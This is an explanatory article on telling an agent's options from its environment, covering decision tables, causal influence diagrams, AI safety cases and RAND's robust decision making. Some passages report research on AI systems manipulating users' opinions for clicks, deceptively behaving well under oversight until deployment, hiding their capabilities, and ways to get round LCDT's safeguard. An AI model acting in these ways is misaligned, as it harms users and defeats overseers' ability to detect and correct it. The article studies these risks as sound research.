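# Confusing an agent's options with its environment in AI planning and safety cases

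## What does it mean to confuse an agent's options with its environment?

A plan describes both what the planner will do and how everything else will turn out, including what other people will do, how well machines will perform, and how chance events will turn out. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, separates the two, but in ordinary planning people easily mix them. A company that writes "we will release the tool and customers will monitor its use" has put a decision and a forecast into one sentence, using "will" for both and stating them with equal confidence.

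Confusing options with environment can lead a planner into two errors. It may treat something as its own choice when chance or other people will decide it (overstated control), or treat something as fixed when its own choice would change it (understated control). These labels are descriptions, not established terms. The planner may be a program that picks a robot's next movement, a company deciding how to release an AI model, or a government.

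### Options, environment and outcomes

An agent is whoever or whatever makes the decision. An option is something the agent can bring about by deciding to. (In reinforcement learning, where AI programs learn from rewards, "option" can also mean a multi-step action, which is unrelated.) The environment is everything else that the outcome depends on. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* lays this out as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world: "The agent decides the row, the world decides the column".

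Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* reprints a classic table of this kind from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the egg is bad, breaking it into the bowl ruins the five good eggs, while breaking it into the saucer only leaves a saucer to wash. The cook chooses among these three acts but cannot choose whether the egg is bad. Using the saucer reveals the egg's condition without changing it.

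An agent can know about something without controlling it. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto (2018) place the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge." A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so even a robot's motors and joints usually count as environment. The boundary also depends on the task. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals or choices of where to go, and in some harder cases people dispute where the boundary belongs.

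### Chosen, influenced and fixed factors

Two categories are too few for planning, because an agent can affect a factor without controlling it. A factor is chosen if the agent sets it by deciding. It is influenced if the agent does not set it but its probabilities depend on which option the agent takes. It is fixed if its probabilities are the same for every option. A fixed factor can still be unknown or uncertain, like the roll of a die or the freshness of the sixth egg. Influenced and fixed factors both belong to the environment.

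Most of the confusion involves factors that an agent can influence but not control. The agent may notice its influence and mistake it for control, or notice that it lacks control and overlook the influence it does have.

In Heckerman and Shachter's medical example, a physician recommends for or against a treatment, the patient then takes it or does not, and the patient recovers or does not. The physician chooses the recommendation and influences whether the patient takes the treatment, since some patients follow advice. But how a given patient would respond to each recommendation is fixed. Compliers take the treatment only if the physician recommends it, defiers do the reverse, and other patients always take it or never do. Combining these four types of response with the possible results for the patient's health gives sixteen patterns. Heckerman and Shachter rule out four of them, in which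 the advice would change the patient's recovery without changing whether he took the treatment. The physician cannot alter which of the remaining twelve patterns a patient fits, and the pattern and the recommendation together determine whether he takes the treatment and whether he recovers.

They call a variable "unresponsive" to a decision if, in every state of the world that the decision maker thinks possible, it has the same value under every act. This condition is slightly stronger than "fixed", because calculating an average only requires the variable's probabilities to be the same under every act.

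How a factor is classified depends on which options are listed. The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of choosing whether to live on a boat, with one column for the boat being seaworthy and one for it not being seaworthy. She describes such states as conditions outside the chooser's control. But if the table also has a row for repairing the boat, seaworthiness becomes a factor the chooser can influence.

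### A worked example: who switches the monitoring on?

Suppose a developer sells an AI model to other businesses, together with monitoring software that flags dangerous uses. The developer can ship the monitoring switched off and let customers turn it on (A), build it in so that it always runs (B), or ship it switched on and let customers turn it off (C). The figures below are hypothetical, and higher is better.

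| Option | Value if customers have it on | Value if they do not | Probability that they have it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: customers switch it on | 100 | −200 | 0.6 |
| B: built in | 60 | 60 | makes no difference |
| C: on by default | 90 | −210 | 0.95 |

To compare options whose outcomes are uncertain, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This is the probability-weighted value, which textbooks call expected value or expected utility:

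- A: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = −20
- B: 60
- C: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−210) = 75

The developer should choose C. Option B lets the developer choose whether the monitoring runs, but it scores 30 points less than the good outcome of C and 40 less than the good outcome of A. At these probabilities, that control is worth slightly less than the points it gives up.

If the developer assumes that customers will switch the monitoring on, A looks worth 100, C 90 and B 60, so the developer picks A. A's true value is −20, which is 95 points less than C's. This error is overstated control, because the plan treats the customers' decision as the developer's own.

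The opposite error can start from good data. Suppose the developer surveys customers who have the product in form A, finds that 60 percent of them run the monitoring, and treats 0.6 as a fact about customers. Applied to C, that figure gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × (−210) = −30. A scores −20 and B scores 60, so the developer picks B and loses 15 points compared with C. The survey was accurate, but the developer applied its result to a product with a different default, and the default changes how many customers run the monitoring.

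The loss is only 15 because of the particular figures used here. If the developer had measured 0.95 under option C and applied it to A, A would have seemed worth 85, and the developer would have chosen it and lost 95 points. No single probability applied to both options can put C ahead of A, because A is worth 10 points more than C whether or not the monitoring runs. A developer who treats the customers' behaviour as fixed therefore rules out C, the best option, before looking at any data.

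The entry *Decision Theory* contains a table with the same flaw. A man who has to drive home from a party is deciding whether to drink or stay sober. If there is an accident, drinking scores −100 and sobriety −101; if there is none, drinking scores 1 and sobriety 0. Drinking scores one point higher either way, but the table leaves out that drinking makes an accident more likely. The entry calls such problems ill-formed because, in a well-formed problem, the agent does not believe that she can causally influence which state occurs.

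One repair is to give each row its own probabilities, as in the calculation that favoured C. The other is to redraw the columns the way Heckerman and Shachter sort patients. If no customer runs monitoring only when the default is off, the two probabilities imply that 60 percent of customers run it under either default, 35 percent keep whatever default they find, and 5 percent never run it. These proportions are the same whichever option is chosen. For the customers who keep the default, A scores −200 and C scores 90, so A is no longer better in every column. The averages are still −20 for A and 75 for C.

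### The correct rule and the faulty ones

Let *a* stand for an option and *e* for an event in the environment. V(a, e) is the value of the outcome they produce, and P(e | a) is the probability of the event if the agent takes that option. The three ways of valuing an option are then:

- Correct rule: choose the *a* with the largest Σₑ P(e | a) · V(a, e)
- Overstated control: choose the *a* with the largest maxₑ V(a, e)
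- Understated control: choose the *a* with the largest Σₑ P(e) · V(a, e)

An agent should choose the action with the best average result across the events it can't control. Overstated control, in its pure form, means maximising over those events too, as if the agent could choose them. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) states the correct rule for programs that learn from recorded behaviour: "maximize over the controllable (actions) and take expectations over uncontrollable" factors. In the paper's example, one action has a 1 percent chance of yielding 100, and another yields 10 for certain. The first action is worse because it yields only 1 on average, but an agent that maximises over both actions and events picks it because 100 is more than 10.

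The symbols also suggest how to tell these errors from ordinary bad forecasting. If a developer sincerely but wrongly estimates that 95 percent of customers will switch on the monitoring under A, better evidence would correct the estimate and with it the choice. The rule for overstated control leaves out P, so no finding about how often customers switch on the monitoring can change the answer. The rule for understated control includes P but without *a*, so it can't use evidence about how customers respond to a changed default.

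Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, used a simulation to show how persistent the first of these faults is. Agents learned by trial and error to move through a small maze with two ends. One end always gave a reward of 0.2. The other was a gamble that lost 0.2 nine times in ten and won 0.8 otherwise, an average of −0.1. Agents that maximised over actions and averaged over results did not take up the gamble. Agents that maximised over both actions and results came to prefer it, each at a different time, depending on when it first won. Later losses did not change this preference, because the agents' learning rule gave losses no weight.

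Broekens and Baarslag acknowledge that maximising over events is an extreme, so they also tried a milder version that shifted the probabilities towards better results. Those agents avoided the original gamble and came to gamble only when the stakes were large enough. The simulation models a rule and is weak evidence about human gamblers, but it suggests that a partial version of the error can stay hidden while the stakes are low.

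When decisions and events alternate over time, the calculation must alternate between averaging over what the agent may perceive and maximising over what it may do. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* describes this method, known as expectimax. The order matters because, as Nielsen and Jensen point out in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, maximising and summing do not in general commute. Swapping them amounts to letting the agent see the event before it acts. A developer who could learn each customer's habits before shipping would use A for those who always run the monitoring, C for those who keep the default and B for those who never run it, and would average 94.5 instead of 75. That gain is real only if the developer can in fact learn those habits before shipping.

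Worst-case and regret rules are defensible alternatives to averaging over events when there are no trusted probabilities. They also treat events as outside the agent's control, as averaging does.

Different fields have named these faults separately. Broekens and Baarslag use the term "outcome optimism" for a fault they consider close to wishful thinking. Yang and colleagues call a learned policy "inconsistent" when asking it for a high reward produces something quite different. The nearest term for understated control in *Decision Theory* is the ill-formed problem, in which the states depend on the acts. These terms are not equivalent, since inconsistency is a symptom and optimism is a disposition, but the same misplaced variable can cause all of these faults.

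### Policies, world models and safety cases

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each action. Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty cans and must decide, at each level of battery charge, whether to search, wait or go back to recharge. If it searches on a low battery, it may find more cans, or it may get stranded and lose 3 points for having to be rescued. The policy determines whether the robot searches but not whether the battery lasts, so a sound way of choosing the policy has to take the rescues into account.

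In many recent systems, the probabilities come from a world model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines this as a learned or partly learned model that takes the history so far and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may develop. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is, but holds that a useful one must predict both which observations tend to occur together and how the environment changes when someone intervenes in it. Whether a model takes candidate actions matters a good deal for planning, because a model that takes none can forecast that 60 percent of customers will run the monitoring but not what a new default would do.

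Companies and regulators more often set out their reasoning in prose, for example in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. They trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives for the system, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. The practice is still new for the most advanced AI. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

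A safety case for the developer in the example might claim that monitoring will detect dangerous use. Under option B, the developer can support this claim with tests of its own software. Under options A and C, the developer also needs evidence about customers, gathered under the default it actually ships.

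## How does a causal influence diagram tell a choice from an event?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes in which squares stand for what the agent decides, circles for what its environment determines, and diamonds for what the agent is trying to achieve. When the developer chooses how to ship its monitoring software, the default setting is a square, whether customers run the monitoring is a circle, and the developer's payoff is a diamond. Arrows run from the default to customers' use of the monitoring, and from both to the payoff. A planner who draws customers' use as a square overstates the developer's control, and one who omits the arrow from the default to customers' use understates it.

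### Nodes and arrows

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a definition that much later work on AI builds on. The graph has no cycles, so no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. It has three kinds of node:

- A decision node is a variable that the agent sets.
- A chance node, which they call a structure node, is a variable that the world sets.
- A utility node is part of the agent's objective, and no arrows leave it.

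An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first variable directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the first variable's value when it decides.

In a causal influence diagram, each chance or utility node has a function that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it and from its own random input. A choice is formally a decision node, a variable that has no function until the agent supplies one by adopting a policy. The diagram then becomes an ordinary causal model in which the agent's action has causes like everything else.

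The arrows missing from a diagram matter as much as those drawn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram for an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Sunshine affects the reported temperature, but nobody has measured the sunshine itself. The developers choose the reward, but it must be computed from things they observe, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true can earn the same reward as one that reports what it believes.

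### Intervening and observing

Suppose half of the developer's customers are careful and half are careless, and that 90 percent of the careful ones and 30 percent of the careless ones switch the monitoring on when they have to do it themselves. This gives the 60 percent in the earlier example. Suppose also that misuse occurs each year at 2 percent of careful customers and 10 percent of careless ones, whether or not the monitoring runs, because it only flags misuse afterwards.

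Three quarters of the customers who run the monitoring are careful, so their misuse rate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 percent. Only one in eight of the others is careful, and their rate is 0.125 × 2 + 0.875 × 10 = 9 percent. Building the monitoring in for everyone would leave the overall rate at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 percent, the same as before, though a developer who sees the two groups' rates may expect it to fall to 4 percent.

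In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(misuse | on) is 4 percent and P(misuse | do(on)) is 6 percent. The "do" marks an intervention, which replaces a variable's function with a constant. This removes the arrows into that variable, here the arrow from carefulness to monitoring, and leaves all the other functions unchanged. If a customer is made to run the monitoring, the fact that it is on is no longer evidence that the customer is careful. Some sequence models mistakenly treat their own actions as observations instead of interventions.

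Real options seldom act directly on only one variable. Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving someone a large sum of money and telling him that it is stolen. This makes him wealthier, but for most people the gift would also affect happiness directly, so we can't use it to learn how wealth alone affects happiness. Built-in monitoring could likewise annoy customers or make them wary. The diagram would then need an arrow directly from the default to misuse.

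### Two tests for placing a variable

Before deciding where a variable belongs, one has to define it exactly. A variable passes the clarity test proposed by the decision analyst Ronald Howard if a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future could say which value it takes. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter treat "cardiovascular status" as too vague to pass and replace it with the average diameter of a person's major coronary arteries, as measured by angiography one year from now. Similarly, "customers use the monitoring" is too vague, but "the share of accounts with the software switched on 90 days after delivery" would pass.

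Even the clairvoyant can know the future only given the decisions still to be made. The other test is therefore whether the variable is unresponsive to the decision, meaning that it takes the same value whatever the decision maker chooses. If it is, no chain of arrows should lead from the decision to the variable. For example, someone deciding whether to smoke would draw no arrow from that decision to genotype.

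A variable can respond to a decision even if its probabilities stay the same. In Heckerman and Shachter's *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), someone bets on a fair coin, and the chance of winning is one half for either bet. In an ordinary influence diagram, arrows into chance nodes represent only probabilistic dependence, so the diagram can leave out the arrow from the bet to winning. But for any given toss, changing the bet changes whether the person wins, so a causal influence diagram has to include that arrow.

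Timing gives a practical check, because nobody can observe a variable that responds to a decision until the decision is made. The developer can look up a customer's industry before picking a default, but it can't look up whether the customer will run the monitoring.

A variable that responds to the decision is still a chance node unless the agent can choose its value. Both tests show only what the decision maker believes, which may be false. Heckerman and Shachter consider one person who thinks smoking causes lung cancer and another who thinks a gene causes both the cancer and the pleasure of smoking. The two would draw different diagrams, and each would be reasoning correctly from their own beliefs.

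### What the arrows imply about incentives

Everitt and colleagues use the diagram to predict what a trained system will try to do. In their main example, a system chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The system is given a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and both the posts and the changed opinions affect clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but do not want the system to manipulate the user into clicking more predictably.

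A variable has value of control if the system would gain from being able to set it. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the variable if its decision can affect its reward through that variable. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The user's original opinions can have value of control, but the system has no instrumental control incentive on them because the posts come too late to change them. The opinions the user holds after seeing the posts can have both.

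Some hypothetical numbers make this concrete. Say that a user's opinion ends up either hardened or moderate. Political posts leave 70 percent of users hardened, and apolitical posts leave 20 percent hardened. Hardened users click on 80 percent of political posts and 40 percent of apolitical ones, while moderate users click on 20 percent and 50 percent. The system's forecast of clicks per post depends on how its designers draw opinion:

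| How the diagram treats opinion | Political posts | Apolitical posts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to posts | 0.62 | 0.48 | Political |
| No arrow from posts (20 percent hardened) | 0.32 | 0.48 | Apolitical |
| A decision of the system | 0.80 | 0.50 | Political |

The formal definition of the incentive compares the reward under the best policy with the reward if only opinion were changed to what it would have been under a different decision. If the system shows political posts but opinions stay as they would be after apolitical posts, clicks fall from 0.62 to 0.32. So nearly half of the reward from political posts comes from hardening opinions.

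Without the arrow from posts to opinion, the path disappears and so does the incentive. But if the posts do change opinions, the analyst has overlooked the risk, and a system that plans with this diagram has misjudged its own choices. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a similar case in an economic model by Schumacher and Thysen. A worker overlooks how cold calling affects reputation and so overrates cold calling. Her employer can exploit this to get her to make calls that would otherwise be too expensive to induce.

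Drawing opinion as a decision of the system also turns the arrow from posts into an information link. The diagram then implies that the system knows the posts when it sets the opinion. It no longer shows that posts change opinions, which is the actual route of influence. The forecast of 0.80 is also too high, since only 70 percent of users harden. If political posts hardened only 40 percent, they would earn 0.44 and apolitical posts would be better, but the bottom row of the table would stay the same.

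The graph alone can't show how strong an incentive is. If the diagram is right, an incentive can exist only where there is a path, and each such path would create one under some set of numbers consistent with the diagram. Side effects do not count as incentives, so a system may still change people's opinions even if it gains nothing by doing so.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path through changed opinions. They warn that the predictor must not include the effect of earlier posts on opinion, and suggest training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw that post alone.

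In a later paper, *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, show why this condition matters. They point out that developers commonly train click predictors on past user data. If people had reacted to posts differently, the data would have been different, and so would the predictor and the system trained on that predictor. The system may therefore still adapt to how people can be influenced, although the original diagram shows no such path. They conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if the functions behind the chance and utility nodes do not themselves depend on how other parts of the system work.

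### Giving other people their own decisions

The customers who run or ignore the monitoring also make decisions, and a chance node with a probability doesn't represent their reasons. A multi-agent influence diagram gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Koller and Milch introduced these diagrams, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes their work as the first synthesis of game theory with Pearl's approach to causation.

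Adding a square for the customers changes how the developer predicts their decision, but it gives the developer no new options, because that decision is still part of its environment. Instead of assuming a percentage, the developer asks what each customer would choose, given what that customer wants and knows. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own policy. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) draws one conflict both ways, first with a single decision maker and then with the adversary's move as a decision too. The difference matters when the adversary can respond, because a frequency measured against one defence may not hold against another.

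It also matters whether the others know about a change before they choose. Kenton and colleagues take this distinction from Hammond and colleagues' *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Customers can adjust their policies to a new default if the developer announces it, but if the developer changes the software secretly, they keep the policies they chose for the old version, at least until they find out.

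*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends the diagrams to agents with mistaken beliefs about the game or about one another. In one of its examples, an AI system knows how capable it is and decides whether to reveal its full ability or appear less capable. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses multi-agent diagrams to design targeted interventions in groups of agents that learn together.

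### Finding the decisions by experiment

In a complicated system, it may be unclear which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose identifying them by changing the consequences of a variable and checking whether the variable adapts.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

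The mouse's choice is a decision because the mouse's rule for choosing changes when the consequences change, and would stop changing if the choice had no effects. The mouse's final position is a chance variable, since moving the cheese does not change how slippery the ice is. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The answer can depend on how much of the system one includes. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before, so by this test it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues generally count the process that trains a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but not the policy once its parameters are frozen.

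Mistaking a decision for an event can make a system look safer than it is. In a common design, a critic predicts the reward of each action, and an actor picks the one with the highest prediction. If the analyst treats the actor as part of the environment, the critic's only goal appears to be accurate prediction, and the diagram shows no incentive to influence the world. But the combined system clearly does select actions to influence it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies both decisions, although they note that multi-agent diagrams still need a suitable definition of incentives.

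The procedure assumes that agents respond optimally and that the experimenter can change the relevant consequences and let the agents learn of the change. When a person and a robot share the same goal, it wrongly merges them into a single agent. Its results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a real decision, the procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions. In some systems the agent is part of the environment, which makes choosing the variables even harder.

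Other recent work automates drawing the diagrams. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model list the external factors, its available actions and its goals as a causal influence diagram before it acts, and revise the diagram as it proceeds. This lets others inspect the model's assumptions, though a misplaced node will still mislead the model. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds a utility node to an existing causal graph for each variable that contributes value of its own, but not for variables that matter only through their effects.

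### Understating control on purpose

Leaving out an arrow is normally a mistake, but some designers do it deliberately so that a system will not steer people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate" parts of the environment, meaning those that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a suitable reward for, such as a person's political beliefs.

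An ordinary agent scores an action by all its effects on reward. An agent with a path-specific objective ignores the effects that pass through the delicate variable. It scores each action as if that variable took the value it would have had under some default action. The designers can estimate this value by simulating a default policy, assuming a natural trend, or using the variable's present value.

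In one small test case, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way, whom the agent can push into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. An agent that holds the person's position fixed when evaluating its plans finds no benefit in pushing, so it takes the long path. It still responds to actual events, so if the person falls into the river for another reason, it takes the short path. Whether that is acceptable depends on the case, since the objective gives no weight to the person's welfare.

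Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive to influence people is therefore safe only if the remaining influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove. When a problem spans more than one time step, experiments also can't identify the effects the method needs, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also draw the graph correctly and decide which variables are delicate, and that decision is partly moral.

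The online post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* makes a more sweeping proposal. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal consequences. An LCDT agent follows the same rule, but first cuts the final link in every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It replaces each cut link with a fixed prior expectation about its own decision. The agent can know that it influences people, but it disregards this when it chooses.

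LCDT is meant to prevent deception. Suppose an agent does not know whether it is in training, where an overseer will catch bad behaviour, or in deployment, where nobody is checking. A capable planner may behave well at first in order to misbehave later. An LCDT agent assumes that its behaviour cannot affect the overseer, so it has no reason to wait. It misbehaves in training too, where developers can see and correct the problem.

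This is a major limitation, because an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door. If it had to choose the default for the monitoring software, it would assume that the default has no effect on customers. It would expect to ship the version that customers switch on themselves, so it would apply the 60 percent figure to every version. It would then choose built-in monitoring, which is 15 points worse than the best option. The post therefore recommends LCDT mainly for systems that simulate other agents, where influencing people is not part of the job.

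Critics raised further problems in the comments on the post. If an LCDT agent burns someone's kite, it must still expect that person to be as likely to fly the kite as before, so its beliefs become inconsistent. It may also accept terrible side effects on people for a tiny gain elsewhere, or delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will act the same regardless. One defender accepted the inconsistency but replied that such behaviour would at least show up in training. This is a reasonable answer for deception, but developers would still have to train an agent that ignores most of the harm it could do to people.

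Critics also found ways round the cut. For example, the agent could swap the wiring of two buttons, which changes the effect of a person's choice without changing the choice. The method also depends on the model labelling people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none labelled as an agent, there is no link to cut, and the LCDT agent can plan to manipulate that person like any other object.

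## How does robust decision making keep choices apart from uncertainties?

Robust decision making is a method of planning for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Analysts list the decision maker's options separately from the factors the decision maker can't control. They then test each strategy by computer against hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors, look for the combinations in which it fails, and revise it. A planner who follows this procedure can't simply assume a convenient future. But the protection depends on how good the lists are, and they are hardest to draw up when several governments share a problem or when later governments will inherit the plan.

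The method suits what its developers call deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for situations where analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different events are, or how to value the outcomes.

### The XLRM table

Lempert and colleagues sort everything in the analysis into four groups, known by the letters XLRM:

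- Exogenous uncertainties (X) are factors outside the decision maker's control that may affect whether a strategy succeeds.
- Levers (L) are the near-term actions open to the decision maker. A strategy is a combination of levers.
- Relationships (R) connect levers and uncertainties to outcomes, usually through a computer model.
- Measures (M) are standards for ranking the outcomes. An analysis can use several if people disagree about what matters.

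A plan's own targets can belong to two of these groups. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. The agency could choose to pursue these goals, but it couldn't be sure of reaching them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reports that when RAND analysed the plan, it treated the agency's success as an uncertainty, alongside the climate and the price of imported water.

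Analysts can also make the mistake of listing something under X that a strategy would change. Within any one future, a factor under X has the same value whichever strategy they test, so the model has to calculate anything that depends on the strategy. In the monitoring example, the customers' habits would go under X, and R would calculate how many customers run the monitoring under each default.

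### The procedure

After framing the decision with the XLRM table, analysts test each strategy against many possible futures, find what the failures have in common, and use that to improve the strategy. They repeat the cycle until the decision makers settle on a plan.

The water agency's original plan ignored climate change. RAND's analysts ran it through 200 cases and counted it as failing if supply and shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120. A statistical analysis traced these failures to three conditions occurring together: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it seeping into the aquifers, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water. If any of the three was missing, the plan generally did reasonably well.

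The analysts then kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years. That version failed in 25 cases. These counts show how much of the range of assumptions makes a plan fail, not how probable failure is.

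### Worst-case and regret rules

Without trusted probabilities, a planner can't calculate the average value of each strategy. The worst-case rule chooses the strategy whose lowest value is highest. The regret rule instead asks how much each strategy would lose, in each future, compared with the best strategy for that future. In the notation used earlier, the regret of option *a* in event *e* is:

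maxₐ′ V(a′, e) − V(a, e)

Savage's strict version of the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The maximum in the regret formula runs over options while the event stays fixed, so the formula doesn't treat the future as something the planner can choose.

Suppose a city depends on a river and can wait, build a recycling plant or build a larger desalination plant. The weather may be wet or dry, and farms upstream may or may not save water. The values below are hypothetical.

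| Strategy | Wet, farms save | Wet, farms don't | Dry, farms save | Dry, farms don't | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 90 | 60 | −100 | −100 | 135 |
| Recycle | 80 | 75 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Desalinate | 40 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 | 60 |

The worst-case rule favours desalination, which never scores below 35. The regret rule favours recycling, which is never more than 25 points behind the best choice. Desalination does badly on regret because it falls 60 points behind the best choice if the weather is wet and the farms save water.

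Both rules can give too much weight to one extreme future. Savage also warned, and Lempert and colleagues repeat, that members of a group can manipulate the result by misreporting how seriously they take each future. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for strategies with small regret across a wide range of futures and under several measures, and examine the exceptions. They sometimes divide regret by the best attainable value, since falling $100 short of the best strategy matters more when that strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

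### Moving a factor from X to L

Suppose the city's plan states that farms upstream will save water, and the analysts list this as a lever. The analysis then lets the city choose the columns in which the farms save. Depending on the weather, waiting scores 100 or 60 and recycling 80 or 65, while desalination scores 40 either way. Under the worst-case rule, the best option changes from desalination to recycling, and under the regret rule it changes from recycling to waiting. But if the city waits, and the farms don't save water in dry weather, the city scores −100.

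The city might have a real lever if it can pay the farms to save water. Suppose a contract lowers a strategy's score by 15 points and the farms would honour it. Waiting with a contract then scores 85 in wet weather and 45 in dry weather, whatever the farms would have done unpaid. Its largest regret is 20, the smallest of any strategy. The worst-case rule favours recycling with a contract, which never scores below 50. The city builds the same things as under the mistaken plan, but it has paid the farms for the water savings it relies on.

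The new lever also raises the largest regret of recycling without a contract from 25 to 40, although that option's values have not changed. Regret depends on what else the planner could have done, so a false lever also distorts the scores of the real levers.

### Why no fixed strategy was robust

The 2003 study applied the method to the question of what governments should do in the near term to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. Its model, adapted from one called Wonderland, divided the world into a richer North and a poorer South and had 43 adjustable inputs. The main policy option was to speed up decoupling, which is the reduction of pollution per unit of economic output. The study ranked the results by four measures, which differed in whether they covered the North or the whole world and in whether they counted the environment as well as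 income and lifespan.

Lempert and colleagues first tried 16 fixed strategies, which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. By the measure that counted the environment worldwide, adding 1 point in both regions was far too little in futures where economies grew faster than they decoupled. Adding 2 points in the North and 4 in the South worked much better in those futures but was needlessly expensive in futures where pollution would have fallen anyway. Using a computer search, they found that each of the 16 strategies failed badly in a wide range of futures on at least one measure. The right amount of effort depended on growth and technology, which governments could neither set nor foresee, and a fixed strategy could not adjust as these became clearer.

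The next strategies set a target instead of a fixed amount of effort. Under one called No Increase, governments would adjust their policies every year so that, from 2010, decoupling kept pace with economic growth. This did better, but it failed where reducing pollution was very expensive. In its worst case, the cost in the South was about ten times the historical level, and meeting the target wrecked the South's economy. No Increase scored −7 on the worldwide environmental measure and the best alternative scored 6, a regret of 13 points. A regret of 1 point is roughly the difference between the twentieth century as a whole and a full century like the 1930s and 1940s.

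The final strategy, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost in a region exceeded 1 percent of output. Its regret was above 2 points in only 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated how likely these 51 futures would have to be before policymakers should prefer the strategy that did best in them, instead of asking experts how likely the futures were. Each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give them a combined probability of almost 19 percent, compared with about 2 percent if all the futures were equally likely.

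Growth and costs remain uncertainties, under X, even when the government adapts to them. The government's lever is its rule for responding to them, much like a policy in machine learning. This rule does better than a fixed plan because the government sees some of the uncertain factors before committing.

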